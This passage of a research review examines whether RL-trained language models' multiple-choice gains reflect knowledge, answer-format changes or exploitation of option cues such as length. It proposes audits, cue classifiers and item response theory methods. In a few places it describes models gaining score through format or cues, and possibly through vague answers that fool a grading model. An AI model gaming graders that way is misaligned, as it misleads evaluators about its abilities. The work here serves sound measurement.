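Raman and colleagues' study can't establish that reinforcement learning taught reasoning models to exploit options, because it compares different models rather than one model before and after training. The models differ in size, training data and how much they write before answering. The largest models without built-in reasoning also benefited from seeing the options early, so reinforcement learning can't be necessary for the skill.

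At least three of the eleven reasoning models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Developers made them by training existing Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1's responses, not by applying reinforcement learning to them directly. If R1 had learned to work backwards from the options, the smaller models could have learned to do so by imitating it. They could equally have started doing so because imitation made them reason at greater length. The study also doesn't establish whether any of the eleven models was trained with rewards on multiple-choice questions.

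The NOTA results are mixed. In Raman and colleagues' study, NOTA narrowed the gap between reasoning models and the others, as one would expect if reasoning models had been gaining more from the options. In both *None of the Others* and *WiCkeD*, reasoning models' scores tended to fall less than the others' did. Reasoning models may be better both at using the options and at noticing when none of them is right.

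*WiCkeD* contains a closer comparison, between Qwen2.5-7B and a model of the same size and family distilled from R1. When the models answered directly, Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 percentage points, falling from 74.7% to 54.9%. The distilled model lost only 7.3, but it started lower, at 60.8%, and still finished slightly lower, at 53.4%. When the models reasoned in writing on a narrower set of benchmarks, the distilled model lost 2.5 points, while an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that wasn't distilled from R1 lost 1.7. A small drop under NOTA therefore doesn't require reasoning training.

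Comparing scores before and after training avoids most of these problems. For example, Guo and colleagues found that training a model on two-option questions raised its score far more on two-option questions than on ten-option versions of the same questions. A researcher still has to check that the scoring program parsed the responses from before and after training equally well.

### Where the model writes its answer

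Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters using released pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by RLVR on mathematics. Both models in a pair answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC, which the training rewards had not covered. Lyu then scored the stored responses with programs copied from public code.

A grading program has to find the answer in a long piece of text. Many look for a "box", a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final answer to a mathematics problem. A base model may write "The correct answer is B" without a box, and a program that reads only boxes marks it wrong. After training, the model gives the same answer in a box and is marked correct.

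To separate this effect from better answers, Lyu wrote another program that accepts an answer either in a box or stated plainly in the text, and applied it to both models:

format gain = gain reported by the public program − gain found by Lyu's program

Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models had a clear gain to analyze. The public programs reported an average improvement of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from Lyu's program. The 18.5-point difference is the format gain, which makes up 82% of the reported improvement. In a slightly larger set of pairs, 26.6% of the base models' multiple-choice responses that Lyu's program could read contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'.

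Even the remaining 4-point gain may not reflect more knowledge. Lyu's program checks only which option the model chose, so the model could have improved at recall, reasoning or using cues.

### One set of responses, four different gains

One ARC question asks for the average speed of Anna, who ran 100 meters. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct.

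Lyu compared the two models on 500 ARC questions, using a prompt that asked for a boxed letter. The improvement depended on how the program looked for the answer:

| Where the program looks | Improvement after training |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or a plainly stated answer (Lyu's program) | +9.8 points |
| In a box, then for a letter elsewhere in the text | +1.0 point |
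| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

By Lyu's measure, 20.8 of the 30.6 points were format gain, but the remaining 9.8 still overstate the real improvement. Lyu's program found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. The more flexible program in the third row found the correct answer in 43 of those 56. The base model had often written out the chosen option on a line of its own, a form Lyu's program didn't recognize.

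Adding those 43 answers on a 500-question test raises the base model's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, from 78.4% to 87.0%, which leaves an improvement of about 1 point. When language models graded a sample of 80 questions, the two models being compared were each correct 90% of the time. Nearly all of the 30.6-point improvement in this example therefore came from how the answers were scored.

### How far the 82% applies

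The overall estimate was reasonably stable when Lyu changed the method. When language models read a sample of the responses without being told which model had written them, the format share was 77%. The share was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it didn't. The main estimate includes only cases where the public program reported a clear improvement. Including every case with some reported change lowered the estimate to 75%.

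The choice of public program matters more. Two programs that read only boxed answers account for 89% of the total reported gain. For a program that also looks for letters in the text, the format share was 56%. Lyu did not reproduce the developers' own evaluations, so it would be wrong to subtract 82% from their published gains. But answer format could also have contributed to gains reported for other models. In a survey of 18 recent model releases, Lyu found 17 multiple-choice results outside the training subject, and at least 13 of them relied on a program to extract answers from text.

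The format share was only 2% for a larger pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different method, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. When the prompt asked for a box, the base model already used one in 99% of its responses, so training could hardly increase that rate. When the prompt didn't ask for one, even the trained model rarely used a box. Larger models may need less help with layout, but the effects of size and training method can't be separated using only one pair.

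With some prompts, scores can also improve in a third way, because the trained model gives a readable answer more often. In a pilot with different instructions, Lyu's program could not read an answer in 45% of responses from one of the 7-billion-parameter base models, compared with 24% from the trained model. The format share was only 31%, but most of the remaining improvement came from giving a readable answer more often. When both models gave readable answers, their accuracy was almost identical, at 55.8% and 56.7%.

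### What training changes inside the model

Research on models' internal activity also suggests that format changes early and substantially in training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. They examined it at 13 points during training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. For example, a feature might become active at the start of a new step in a solution.

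The features that grew stronger were mostly related to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those related to the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then strengthened the same features in the untrained model. They measured its accuracy both strictly, counting only correct answers in the layout used in training, and leniently, counting correct answers in any layout.

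| Model | Strict accuracy | Responses in the trained layout |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with features strengthened | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Trained | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed much less, so strengthening these features reproduced the main effect of the short training run, which was to put answers where the grader could find them. Strengthening random features did not have this effect.

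In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught the model more than format. When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which a change of layout can't explain. The model's format changed quickly, while its reasoning improved more slowly. A short training run on multiple-choice questions could likewise raise the score a lot before the model had learned much about the subject. But this was a very small model solving open-ended mathematics problems, so the timing may differ for other models and tasks.

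### Rewarding the format alone

If layout matters this much, rewarding it without checking the answer should also raise scores, and it did in two 2025 studies that Lyu cites. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting something in a box. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 13.8 percentage points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single example, and rewarding format alone produced most of the improvement that came from rewarding the correct answer.

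These rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the models any. Part of the improvement could be correct answers that the grader had previously missed. The reward may also have led the models to use skills they already had, for example by making them finish a solution and commit to an answer. Lyu's results give some reason to favor the second explanation, because the base models in that study already boxed nearly all their readable answers to MATH-500 problems. The prompts differed, though, so this is weak evidence.

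If a model's accuracy rises after it is rewarded for correct letters, that is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from them. Many training programs also reward or penalize the layout of the response. Med-RLVR was trained this way, and some of its early improvement could have occurred even with a random answer key.

### Removing format gain first

Format gain changes only whether the program can read an answer, not which option the test-taker chooses. It is therefore neither knowledge nor test-wiseness in the sense that matters here, which helps a test-taker choose the key without knowing the answer. It could arguably count as test-wiseness under Millman, Bishop and Ebel's definition, which includes using the format of a test to get a higher score. A student who fills in an answer sheet neatly enough for the scanner does this while choosing the same options.

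If scores include gains from more readable answers, a model can appear to have gained both knowledge and test-wiseness. Suppose an untrained model chooses correctly on 60 of 100 complete items, and on 40 of the same items when it sees only the options. The scoring program can read half of the model's responses in each test, so it reports scores of 30% and 20%. After training, the model makes the same choices, but the program can now read them all and reports 60% and 40%. The higher score on complete items looks like new knowledge, and the higher choices-only score looks like a new ability to exploit the options, even though Balepur and colleagues showed that choices-only success can have several explanations.

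Comparisons between formats are equally vulnerable to grading errors. If the grading program reads single letters reliably but misses many free-form answers, a model will seem to depend on the options more than it does. If training then teaches the model to format its free-form answers more clearly, it will seem to have become less dependent on the options.

Measuring format gain doesn't require any new training. Researchers can keep the responses from before and after training, score both sets with a second program, and report how often each program finds an answer. They also need to read some of the responses, because a program that seems fair may still favor one model. In a small pilot with a Llama model, Lyu's own program scored the model 19 percentage points lower after training, but the trained model had begun writing its answers in a form the program often missed. Among responses where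 the program found an answer, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after.

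## How can an audit separate knowledge from test-wiseness?

An audit can test a model on several versions of the same questions, both before and after reinforcement learning. Each version removes something that might help the model, such as the options or a familiar order of letters. If the gain from training disappears in one version, the model probably depended on what that version removed.

### Six tests

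| Test | What the model sees | What a change after training suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem-only | The question without its options | A higher score suggests better recall or reasoning | Memorized items, grading errors, questions that are vague without options |
| Choices-only | The options without the question | A higher score suggests more skill at finding the key from the options | Models that infer the question or recognize a true statement |
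| Passage withheld | The question and options without the text, image or video | A higher score suggests more skill at answering without the evidence | General knowledge, memorized passages |
| Shuffled options | The full item with its options in a new order | A smaller gain than in the original order suggests a letter preference or memorized letters | Options such as "both A and B", which depend on the order |
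| Rewritten distractors | The question and key with new wrong options | A smaller gain than with the old distractors suggests that the model relied on them | New distractors that are correct, absurd or different in style |
| Balanced or reversed cues | Full items in which a cue points to the key no more often than chance, or always points to a distractor | A smaller gain than on ordinary items suggests that the model relied on the cue | Edits that also add or remove information |

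A stem-only test measures how well a model answers questions without seeing the options, so it can't detect cues in them. A choices-only test checks for those cues but doesn't measure how well the model answers the question.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a model has learned the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 on average. Two training runs each raise this score to 0.70. After the first, Model A has learned 60% of the answers and still guesses at random on the others, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25. After the second, Model B has still learned only 50%, but on the others it follows a cue that is right 40% of the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4.

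| Test | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Stem-only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Choices-only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Cue-balanced items | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Cue-reversed items | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

On cue-balanced items, the cue points to the correct answer a quarter of the time, so following it is no better than guessing. On cue-reversed items, the cue always points to a wrong answer, so model B misses every question it doesn't know.

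Most real models will probably do some of both. The ordinary and stem-only scores give a rough estimate of how often a model chooses the key when it doesn't know the answer:

success without knowledge = (ordinary score − stem-only score) / (1 − stem-only score)

This is 0.25 for model A and 0.40 for model B. A model that scored 0.70 on ordinary items and 0.55 on the stem-only test would have a value of 0.33. It would have learned some answers and also become better at choosing among options when it didn't know the answer.

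Partial knowledge, as well as a cue, can raise the rate above 0.25. Suppose a model C knows 50% of the answers and gets 40% of the rest right by using partial knowledge to reject weak distractors. It has to see the question to know which options to reject, so its choices-only score stays at 0.25. Its stem-only score doesn't change either, so neither test detects the improvement. Stronger distractors would reveal it by lowering the score on full items from 0.70 toward 0.625.

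The choices-only scores in the table are also idealized, since real models often beat chance without seeing the question. The change in score after training is therefore more informative than the score itself. Even a rise needs checking, because the model may have become better at inferring the missing question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that the apparent rate of shortcuts in TruthfulQA fell from 83% to 6% when they excluded items for which models had inferred the real question.

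### Rewriting distractors

New distractors can easily make an item worse. Guo and colleagues had a language model write replacement distractors for 5,000 medical questions over several rounds, and found 652 that meant the same as the key, affecting 4.4% of the questions. One item offered both "vitamin B1" and "thiamine", two names for the same substance.

MMLU-Pro's added distractors have similar faults. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and has "zero" as its key and "does not change" as a distractor. Asking a model to repair an item doesn't reliably help either. When Balepur and colleagues gave three recent models a list of the writing errors in TruthfulQA items and asked for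 corrections, the models introduced a new error in 56–68% of the corrected versions.

People who know the subject should therefore check the new distractors. Auditors should also repeat the choices-only test on the rewritten items, in case the new options differ from the key in style. Harder distractors will probably lower the model's score both before and after training, so a lower score alone does not indicate test-wiseness. Auditors should instead check whether the gain from training shrinks.

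### Balancing and reversing cues

An audit can balance cues by pairing questions that have the same options but different answers, as Balepur and Rudinger did. This balances even unknown cues in the options, though a word that appears in both the question and the key can still help a test-taker guess. Suitable pairs are also rare. Balepur and Rudinger needed each answer to already be a distractor for the other question, so they could make only 820 items from a collection of 7,611 questions.

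Auditors can also edit a single cue directly, such as option length. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o lengthen the options in MMLU items without adding hints. Lengthening only the correct option raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 60.3% to 89.0%. Lengthening only one wrong option lowered it to 36.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed much less, rising from 85.2% to 89.7% in the first case and falling to 83.3% in the second. None of the models reasoned in writing before answering, so the effect may differ for models that do.

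The researchers checked 100 rewritten examples and found only one that changed the question's meaning. But even a faithful rewrite can make the correct answer easier to recognize by adding true details about it.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) used a fuller design with four versions of each item. Models chose the description that matched a photograph. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs when the descriptions did not name the species.

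| Length of the options | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All long | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| All short | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| Short key, long distractors | 45.2% | 54.5% |
| Long key, short distractors | 92.8% | 80.0% |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues use the all-long version as their baseline and attribute the drop in accuracy for short keys to a bias toward long options. But a short key also describes fewer features of the bird. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 11 percentage points from that baseline when the key was short, but it scored the same with all-short options, so the missing detail could explain its loss. GPT-4o scored 18 points lower with a short key and long distractors than with all-short options, which is better evidence of a bias toward long options. Padding the options with words that carry no information, as Casu and García-García did for students, would separate the effects of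 length and detail more cleanly.

The two studies' results also differ when all the distractors are longer than the key. The models in Atabuzzaman and colleagues' study generally did worse, while those in Zhao and colleagues' text-only study still tended to choose the key. Perhaps the latter were choosing the option whose length differed from the others, not the longest option. An audit of length should therefore include items with one long distractor and items with several.

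### Measuring cues with a classifier

Editing works only for cues the auditor already suspects. A simple classifier can measure several cues at once and show which items contain them. It gives each option a score such as

score = a × relative length + b × words shared with the stem + c × position

and chooses the option with the highest score. (In practice, each position needs its own weight.) The auditor would proceed as follows:

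1. Fit the weights on items from the source used for reinforcement learning, since those are the cues the reward could have taught.
2. Apply the classifier to audit items it has not seen, and divide them into those it answers correctly and those it doesn't.
3. Measure how much the language model improved on each group.

Suppose the classifier follows the same cue as model B and answers 40% of the items correctly. If model B's knowledge is unrelated to the cue, its accuracy on those items rises from 62.5% to 100%. On the remaining items it falls from 62.5% to 50%, because the cue now leads it to a distractor where it might have guessed correctly. Model A improves by 7.5 points on both groups. Splitting the items this way distinguishes the models more clearly than their overall scores do, and it requires no changes to the items.

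The comparison must use gains, because the two groups of items can differ in difficulty. In *BenchMarker*, ten models averaged 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the others. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 60% and 78%. The items with shortcuts may have been harder in other ways, so these scores don't show that the shortcuts were useless.

Comparing gains between groups of items can mislead if the untrained model already answers nearly all the items in one group correctly, because it has little room to improve on them. The auditor can match items by their accuracy before training, but should use separate samples of responses to match the items and to measure the gain. Otherwise, if the untrained model guessed unluckily on an item, later guesses with ordinary luck will look like improvement.

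The classifier can also use word overlap between the stem and the options, a cue that a choices-only test would miss because it omits the stem. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) investigates whether correct answers appear more often than distractors in large collections of text, which is another possible feature. This feature is harder to interpret than length because a student who recognizes a technical term may know something about it.

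A language model trained on the options, like the one Chandak and colleagues used, will probably solve more items than a simple classifier that uses a few hand-picked features. But it may rely partly on knowledge, which makes it less useful for this purpose. Either classifier can only show that cues exist. If the simple one finds nothing, the items may still contain cues that its features don't cover.

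### Grading answers without options

Without options, a model has to write its own answer, which may be right but worded differently from the reference. Exact matching would mark "thiamine" wrong if the reference was "vitamin B1". It also gives a model credit for learning the expected wording, which would look like new knowledge in a before-and-after comparison.

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second language model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and checks whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer. They tested it on difficult mathematics problems that a program could also grade. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

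| Way of grading the same model | Agreement with correct grades |
|---|---|
| Small matching model with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| Much larger model judging without the reference | 0.72 |
| True-or-false judgment of each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Under ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were cases where the model got credit for a problem it couldn't solve without options. The true-or-false method gave almost the right overall accuracy, about 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but was often wrong about which problems the model had solved. An audit needs accurate results for individual items, especially if it compares items with and without cues.

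The researchers also had people grade 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The graders compared responses with a reference answer, often with the help of a web search, so an error in the reference could have misled both them and the models.

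Matching errors can shrink or inflate a gain. If the matching model accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of right ones, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − m) + (1 − true accuracy) × f

If both error rates are 5% before and after training, a true gain of 10 points appears as 9. The larger danger is that training changes these rates. Suppose a model can correctly answer half the questions both before and after training, but learns to give vague answers or list several possibilities when it would otherwise be wrong, so that the matching model accepts 12% of the wrong answers instead of 2%. Measured accuracy then rises by 5 points with no gain in knowledge.

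Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could fool the matching model in this way. An audit can reduce the risk by requiring a single final answer and having people check samples from before and after training without knowing which is which. If training used a matching model to assign rewards, the audit should use a different one.

### Questions that need their options

Questions that begin "Which of the following" don't work in a stem-only test. Others look complete but are too vague. For the question "Which food should a patient on warfarin avoid eating in large amounts?", the reference answer might be "spinach" and the model might reasonably answer "kale". The matching model would probably reject "kale" because it checks only for agreement with the reference.

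The wording filter in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* kept 59% of the questions in MMLU-Pro and 63% of those in another collection of benchmarks. It probably removed some usable questions. It also kept some that a simple program cannot grade, such as a legal question that required both a choice between state and federal law and the reason for it.

Chandak and colleagues instead had people judge whether each question was specific enough and had a unique answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and a larger proportion of those left were from science and mathematics. An audit that uses only these questions may therefore reveal little about subjects with less clear-cut answers.

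The ordinary and stem-only scores must come from the same subset of questions. If the ordinary score also includes vague questions that the stem-only test leaves out, the difference between the scores will partly reflect the different sets of questions. The excluded questions are still useful for the choices-only, shuffling and distractor tests.

Some multiple-choice questions can be rewritten to make sense without options, but rewriting may change what they ask. Zhao and colleagues kept the questions and asked models to judge the correct answer and one distractor separately as true or false. A model got credit only if both judgments were right. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 59.5% this way and 84.7% on the multiple-choice version. This method can be used for "which of the following" questions, but blind guessing would score 25%, and an option can still contain giveaways such as "always".

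### Keeping the comparison fair

An audit must use the same items, instructions and option orders before and after training. The model should also answer each question several times, with the same sampling settings and random seeds (the numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable) in both tests. Lyu fixed the items before generating any responses and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file so that others could verify that it hadn't changed.

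The same program should extract the answers from both sets of responses, because a change of layout can easily look like learning, as the findings on format gain show. Lyu's program counted unreadable responses as wrong, because excluding them could raise measured accuracy if they came mostly from hard items.

That rule can mislead in a choices-only test. Suppose an untrained model refuses to answer 20% of four-option items and guesses on the rest, scoring 0.20. After training, it always guesses and scores 0.25. The score rose only because the model stopped refusing, but the increase could be mistaken for better use of cues. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave each invalid answer a quarter of a mark, the expected value of a guess, which would make both scores 0.25. An audit can report scores under both rules, along with the share of responses that contained a readable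 answer.

The questions should also be new to the model. Searching the web can identify some published questions, but the best automated search in *BenchMarker* missed many that people had found online. Newly written questions are safer, but if their writers carefully avoid cues, a model that learned to exploit correct answers that are longer than the other options will appear not to have learned this. The audit therefore also needs unseen questions from the training source, with that source's usual flaws.

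The scores need confidence intervals, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating them from the difference on each question. For model A's gain of 7.5 points on 1,000 questions, treating the scores before and after training as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±4.1 points. Using the paired differences narrows this to ±2.9 if the model keeps all its old knowledge and guesses afresh on the questions it still can't answer. The unpaired method would need about twice as many questions to be that precise.

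Several responses to one question are not independent evidence, nor are several questions about one passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by resampling whole groups of related results. It can also adjust for the number of comparisons, which matters because an audit with six tests has many chances to produce a false alarm. For three or more models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single analysis that accounts for related questions.

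A third model is useful because some gains may come from extra training on the subject, whatever the format. Researchers can train one copy of the original model on full items and another on the same stems with open answers, then give both copies every test. If only the copy trained with options improves on ordinary items, and its stem-only score stays flat, it probably learned to use the options. Both training sets must leave out questions that make no sense without options. Both copies should also get the same amount of training, although open questions may still provide fewer rewards.

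Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison with MedQA. The table gives accuracy on new MedQA questions.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 59.1% |
| Original multiple choice | 49.3% | 62.1% |
| Options removed | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions left out | 48.0% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten as open questions | 48.4% | 64.4% |

Llama improved more on this test after training without options than after training with them, so its gain didn't require practice at choosing among options. Qwen did better with the original format, but by less than 2 points. Differences this small could change if the researchers repeated the training. On PubMedQA, which Guo and colleagues used as a short-answer test, the other copies of each model scored within 1.3 points of the copy trained on the original items. But PubMedQA's only answers are yes, no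 and maybe, so it is closer to a three-option test than to free recall.

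## What can item response theory add?

The audit's scores are averages that weight every item equally. They can't show whether a gain came from easy or hard questions, and they make it hard to compare groups of items that differ in difficulty. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It uses a record of who answered which item correctly to estimate test-takers' ability and items' properties together. When researchers apply IRT to AI, the test-takers are language models.

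### The three-parameter formula

The version most relevant to multiple choice gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a is its discrimination, or how steeply success rises as ability passes b.
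- c is the lower asymptote, the success rate of very weak test-takers.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) interprets the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) as the chance that the test-taker knows the answer, and c as the chance that a test-taker who doesn't know it guesses correctly. The table applies the formula to an item with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Ability | Chance of knowing the answer | Success if c = 0.25 | Success if c = 0.40 |
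|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −2 | 12% | 34% | 47% |
| θ = 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| θ = 2 | 88% | 91% | 93% |

A cue that raises c from 0.25 to 0.40 adds 13 percentage points for the weak test-taker and 2 for the strong one, who rarely needs to guess. The cue also makes the item worse at measuring weak test-takers, because more of their correct answers don't come from knowledge. At θ = −2, it would take about 1.7 items with the cue to estimate ability as precisely as one item without it.

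### What a high or low c means

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated the guessing parameter c for items from 11 benchmarks. Average c was highest for the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and lowest for Chinese SimpleQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. They suggest that models exploit cues in the format to succeed without understanding, but treat unusually high values as a possible sign that the models had already seen the items. Weak distractors would also raise c. A high c is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but doesn't prove that the item contains a cue.

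A low c doesn't show that an item is free of cues either. Suppose one in five very weak test-takers picks the key because it is the longest option, while the rest pick a distractor based on a common misconception. Then c is 0.20, below the 0.25 expected from blind guessing, even though every correct answer from this group came from the cue. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, also point out that a distractor that attracts many models can push c below chance.

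A more basic limitation is that the formula treats c as a property of the item, the same for every test-taker. Training changes the language model but not the item. In the audit example, model B learned a cue but no new facts, and its score rose from 62.5% to 70%. If c stays at 0.25, B's estimated ability rises from 0 to about 0.41. Model A, which learned new facts and guesses at random on the rest, gets the same estimate.

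An auditor can tell the two apart by keeping the item properties fixed and estimating ability separately on different groups of items. On cue-balanced items, A's estimate is still 0.41 and B's returns to 0. Land and Bikel used this approach to compare abilities across subsets of benchmarks. They found that reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, did better relative to their own averages on questions about which response people prefer than on factual multiple-choice questions.

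Their study also suggests that items with the wrong answer marked as correct could help identify models that score well for reasons other than knowledge. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to choose the official key, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a faulty key. One reward model agreed with the key on 78% of the faulty items they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Knowledge should lower a model's score on such items, so a model that does unusually well on them may have seen them before or learned the habits of the benchmark's creators, though its answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

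### Which wrong answers models choose

The three-parameter formula records only whether an answer was right. The nominal response model, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock introduced in 1972, gives each option its own curve:

P(option k) = exp(aₖθ + dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + dⱼ)

Here dₖ is the option's basic appeal, and aₖ determines how its appeal changes with ability. A distractor based on a half-understood idea may attract mainly test-takers of middling ability, while an absurd one attracts only the weakest.

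Fei and colleagues adapted this formula to language models in their analysis of 31,554 items. In one school-science item, the key is "the Sun", and models with partial knowledge often choose the distractor "Saturn". The researchers calculated that knowing which distractor a model chose roughly doubled the information an average item gave about that model's ability. Using only the models' wrong answers, they could rank the models in nearly the same order as with all the data (correlation 0.94).

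Wrong answers could also help identify what training has taught. A model that learns the subject should choose the correct option more often. One that learns to eliminate absurd options should choose both the correct option and the strong distractors more often. If it has learned to prefer long options, it should choose the longest option more often even when that option is wrong. This last pattern would be especially useful evidence because new knowledge is unlikely to cause it.

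Fei and colleagues' formula has one term for each model's preference for certain option positions and another for how the model guesses when an item is too hard. Their ability estimates correlated better with human ratings of chatbots (0.92) than raw accuracy did (0.87). The guessing term depends only on an option's position, so it can't represent a habit of guessing the longest option. Researchers could add a term for a preference for long options and see whether it grows during RLVR, which the study didn't do. The study's models also answered without written reasoning.

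*Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) points out that the nominal model assumes the chance of choosing the key approaches zero as ability falls. Without an extra term for guessing, the model is poorly suited to very weak test-takers, the group that cues help most.

### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that two groups of test-takers have different chances of answering an item correctly even when their ability is equal. Exam boards check for DIF to find items that are unfair to one group, such as people taking a test in their second language. To study RLVR, researchers could treat models before and after training as the two groups.

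The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test for differential item functioning (DIF), sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 60% of the untrained models in one band answer an item correctly, compared with 80% of the trained ones. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. The method then combines the bands into a single odds ratio. A ratio close to 1 means that models of similar ability have about the same odds of answering the item correctly, whether or not they were trained.

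If items with a cue favor the trained models more than similar items without one, training has probably taught the models to use the cue. The items need to cover similar topics, because a model trained on medical questions could do unusually well on medical items simply because it learned medicine. A single model before and after training isn't enough to fill the bands. Researchers would need many such pairs, or would have to pool the items that share a cue and test them for DIF as a group.

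They would also need to know how much DIF occurs anyway. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) compared three model families with the Llama family and found moderate or large DIF in 30–45% of MMLU items. A researcher who found DIF in a third of items after RLVR might therefore be seeing ordinary variation. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, gives a reason to expect such variation: developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data, so a benchmark may not measure the same thing in all of them.

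Sorting models by total score is also a problem because cues may already have affected that score. A common solution is to choose anchor items, which define the ability scale on which the groups are compared. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used anchors to find which items change in difficulty when translated from English. It chose the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and concluded that the changes came from particular items, not from a general effect of each language. In an audit of RLVR, choosing the most stable items would be risky because a cue that helps equally on most items would make them look stable. Items with balanced cues would be better anchors.

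### A second ability for test-wiseness

A formula can also include two abilities, with θ₁ for knowledge and θ₂ for test-wiseness:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

In this version, d reflects the item's difficulty, and a₂ measures how much test-wiseness affects the chance of a correct answer. The value of a₂ is zero for an item without cues, positive if a cue points to the key, and negative if a cue points to a distractor. Suppose a test-taker has θ₁ = 0 and the items have a₁ = 1, d = 0 and c = 0.25. If θ₂ rises from 0 to 1, the probability of a correct answer rises from 62.5% to about 80% on an item where a₂ = 1, and falls to about 45% where a₂ = −1. On items without cues, it stays at 62.5%.

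It is hard to make sure that θ₂ represents test-wiseness. A program that searches freely for two abilities might find mathematics and factual recall instead. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which items depend on which ability. Paquin and Jain assigned science and mathematics items to one ability and all other subjects to the other. The two abilities were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.965, but separating them still improved predictions of held-out answers.

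An item response model with separate abilities for knowledge and test-wiseness could let ordinary items depend on both, and cue-free or stem-only items depend on knowledge alone. Items whose cues point to a wrong answer would help most in separating the two abilities, because knowledge raises the score on them while test-wiseness lowers it. Choices-only items are less suitable as a pure measure of test-wiseness, because models can sometimes infer the missing question and use knowledge to answer it.

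Research on human exams offers a partial precedent. Tomkowicz and Rogers (2005), in *The Use of One-, Two-, and Three-Parameter and Nominal Item Response Scoring*, divided items from Canadian school-leaving exams in chemistry and social studies by whether students could use a particular test-wise strategy on them. They compared four IRT methods with simply counting correct answers, for students of high, middle and low ability. A study of language models could start with the same division of items.

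### How researchers have used IRT on language models

Most applications aim to make benchmarks shorter or find faulty items. The best-known recent example, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), uses difficulty and discrimination to choose the most informative items for each model, so weak models get easier questions. With ten items per benchmark, its predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by about 10 places on average, compared with 20 for an earlier method. Its formula has no c, so it can't represent guessing separately. The study also excluded post-trained models, and RLVR is normally part of post-training.

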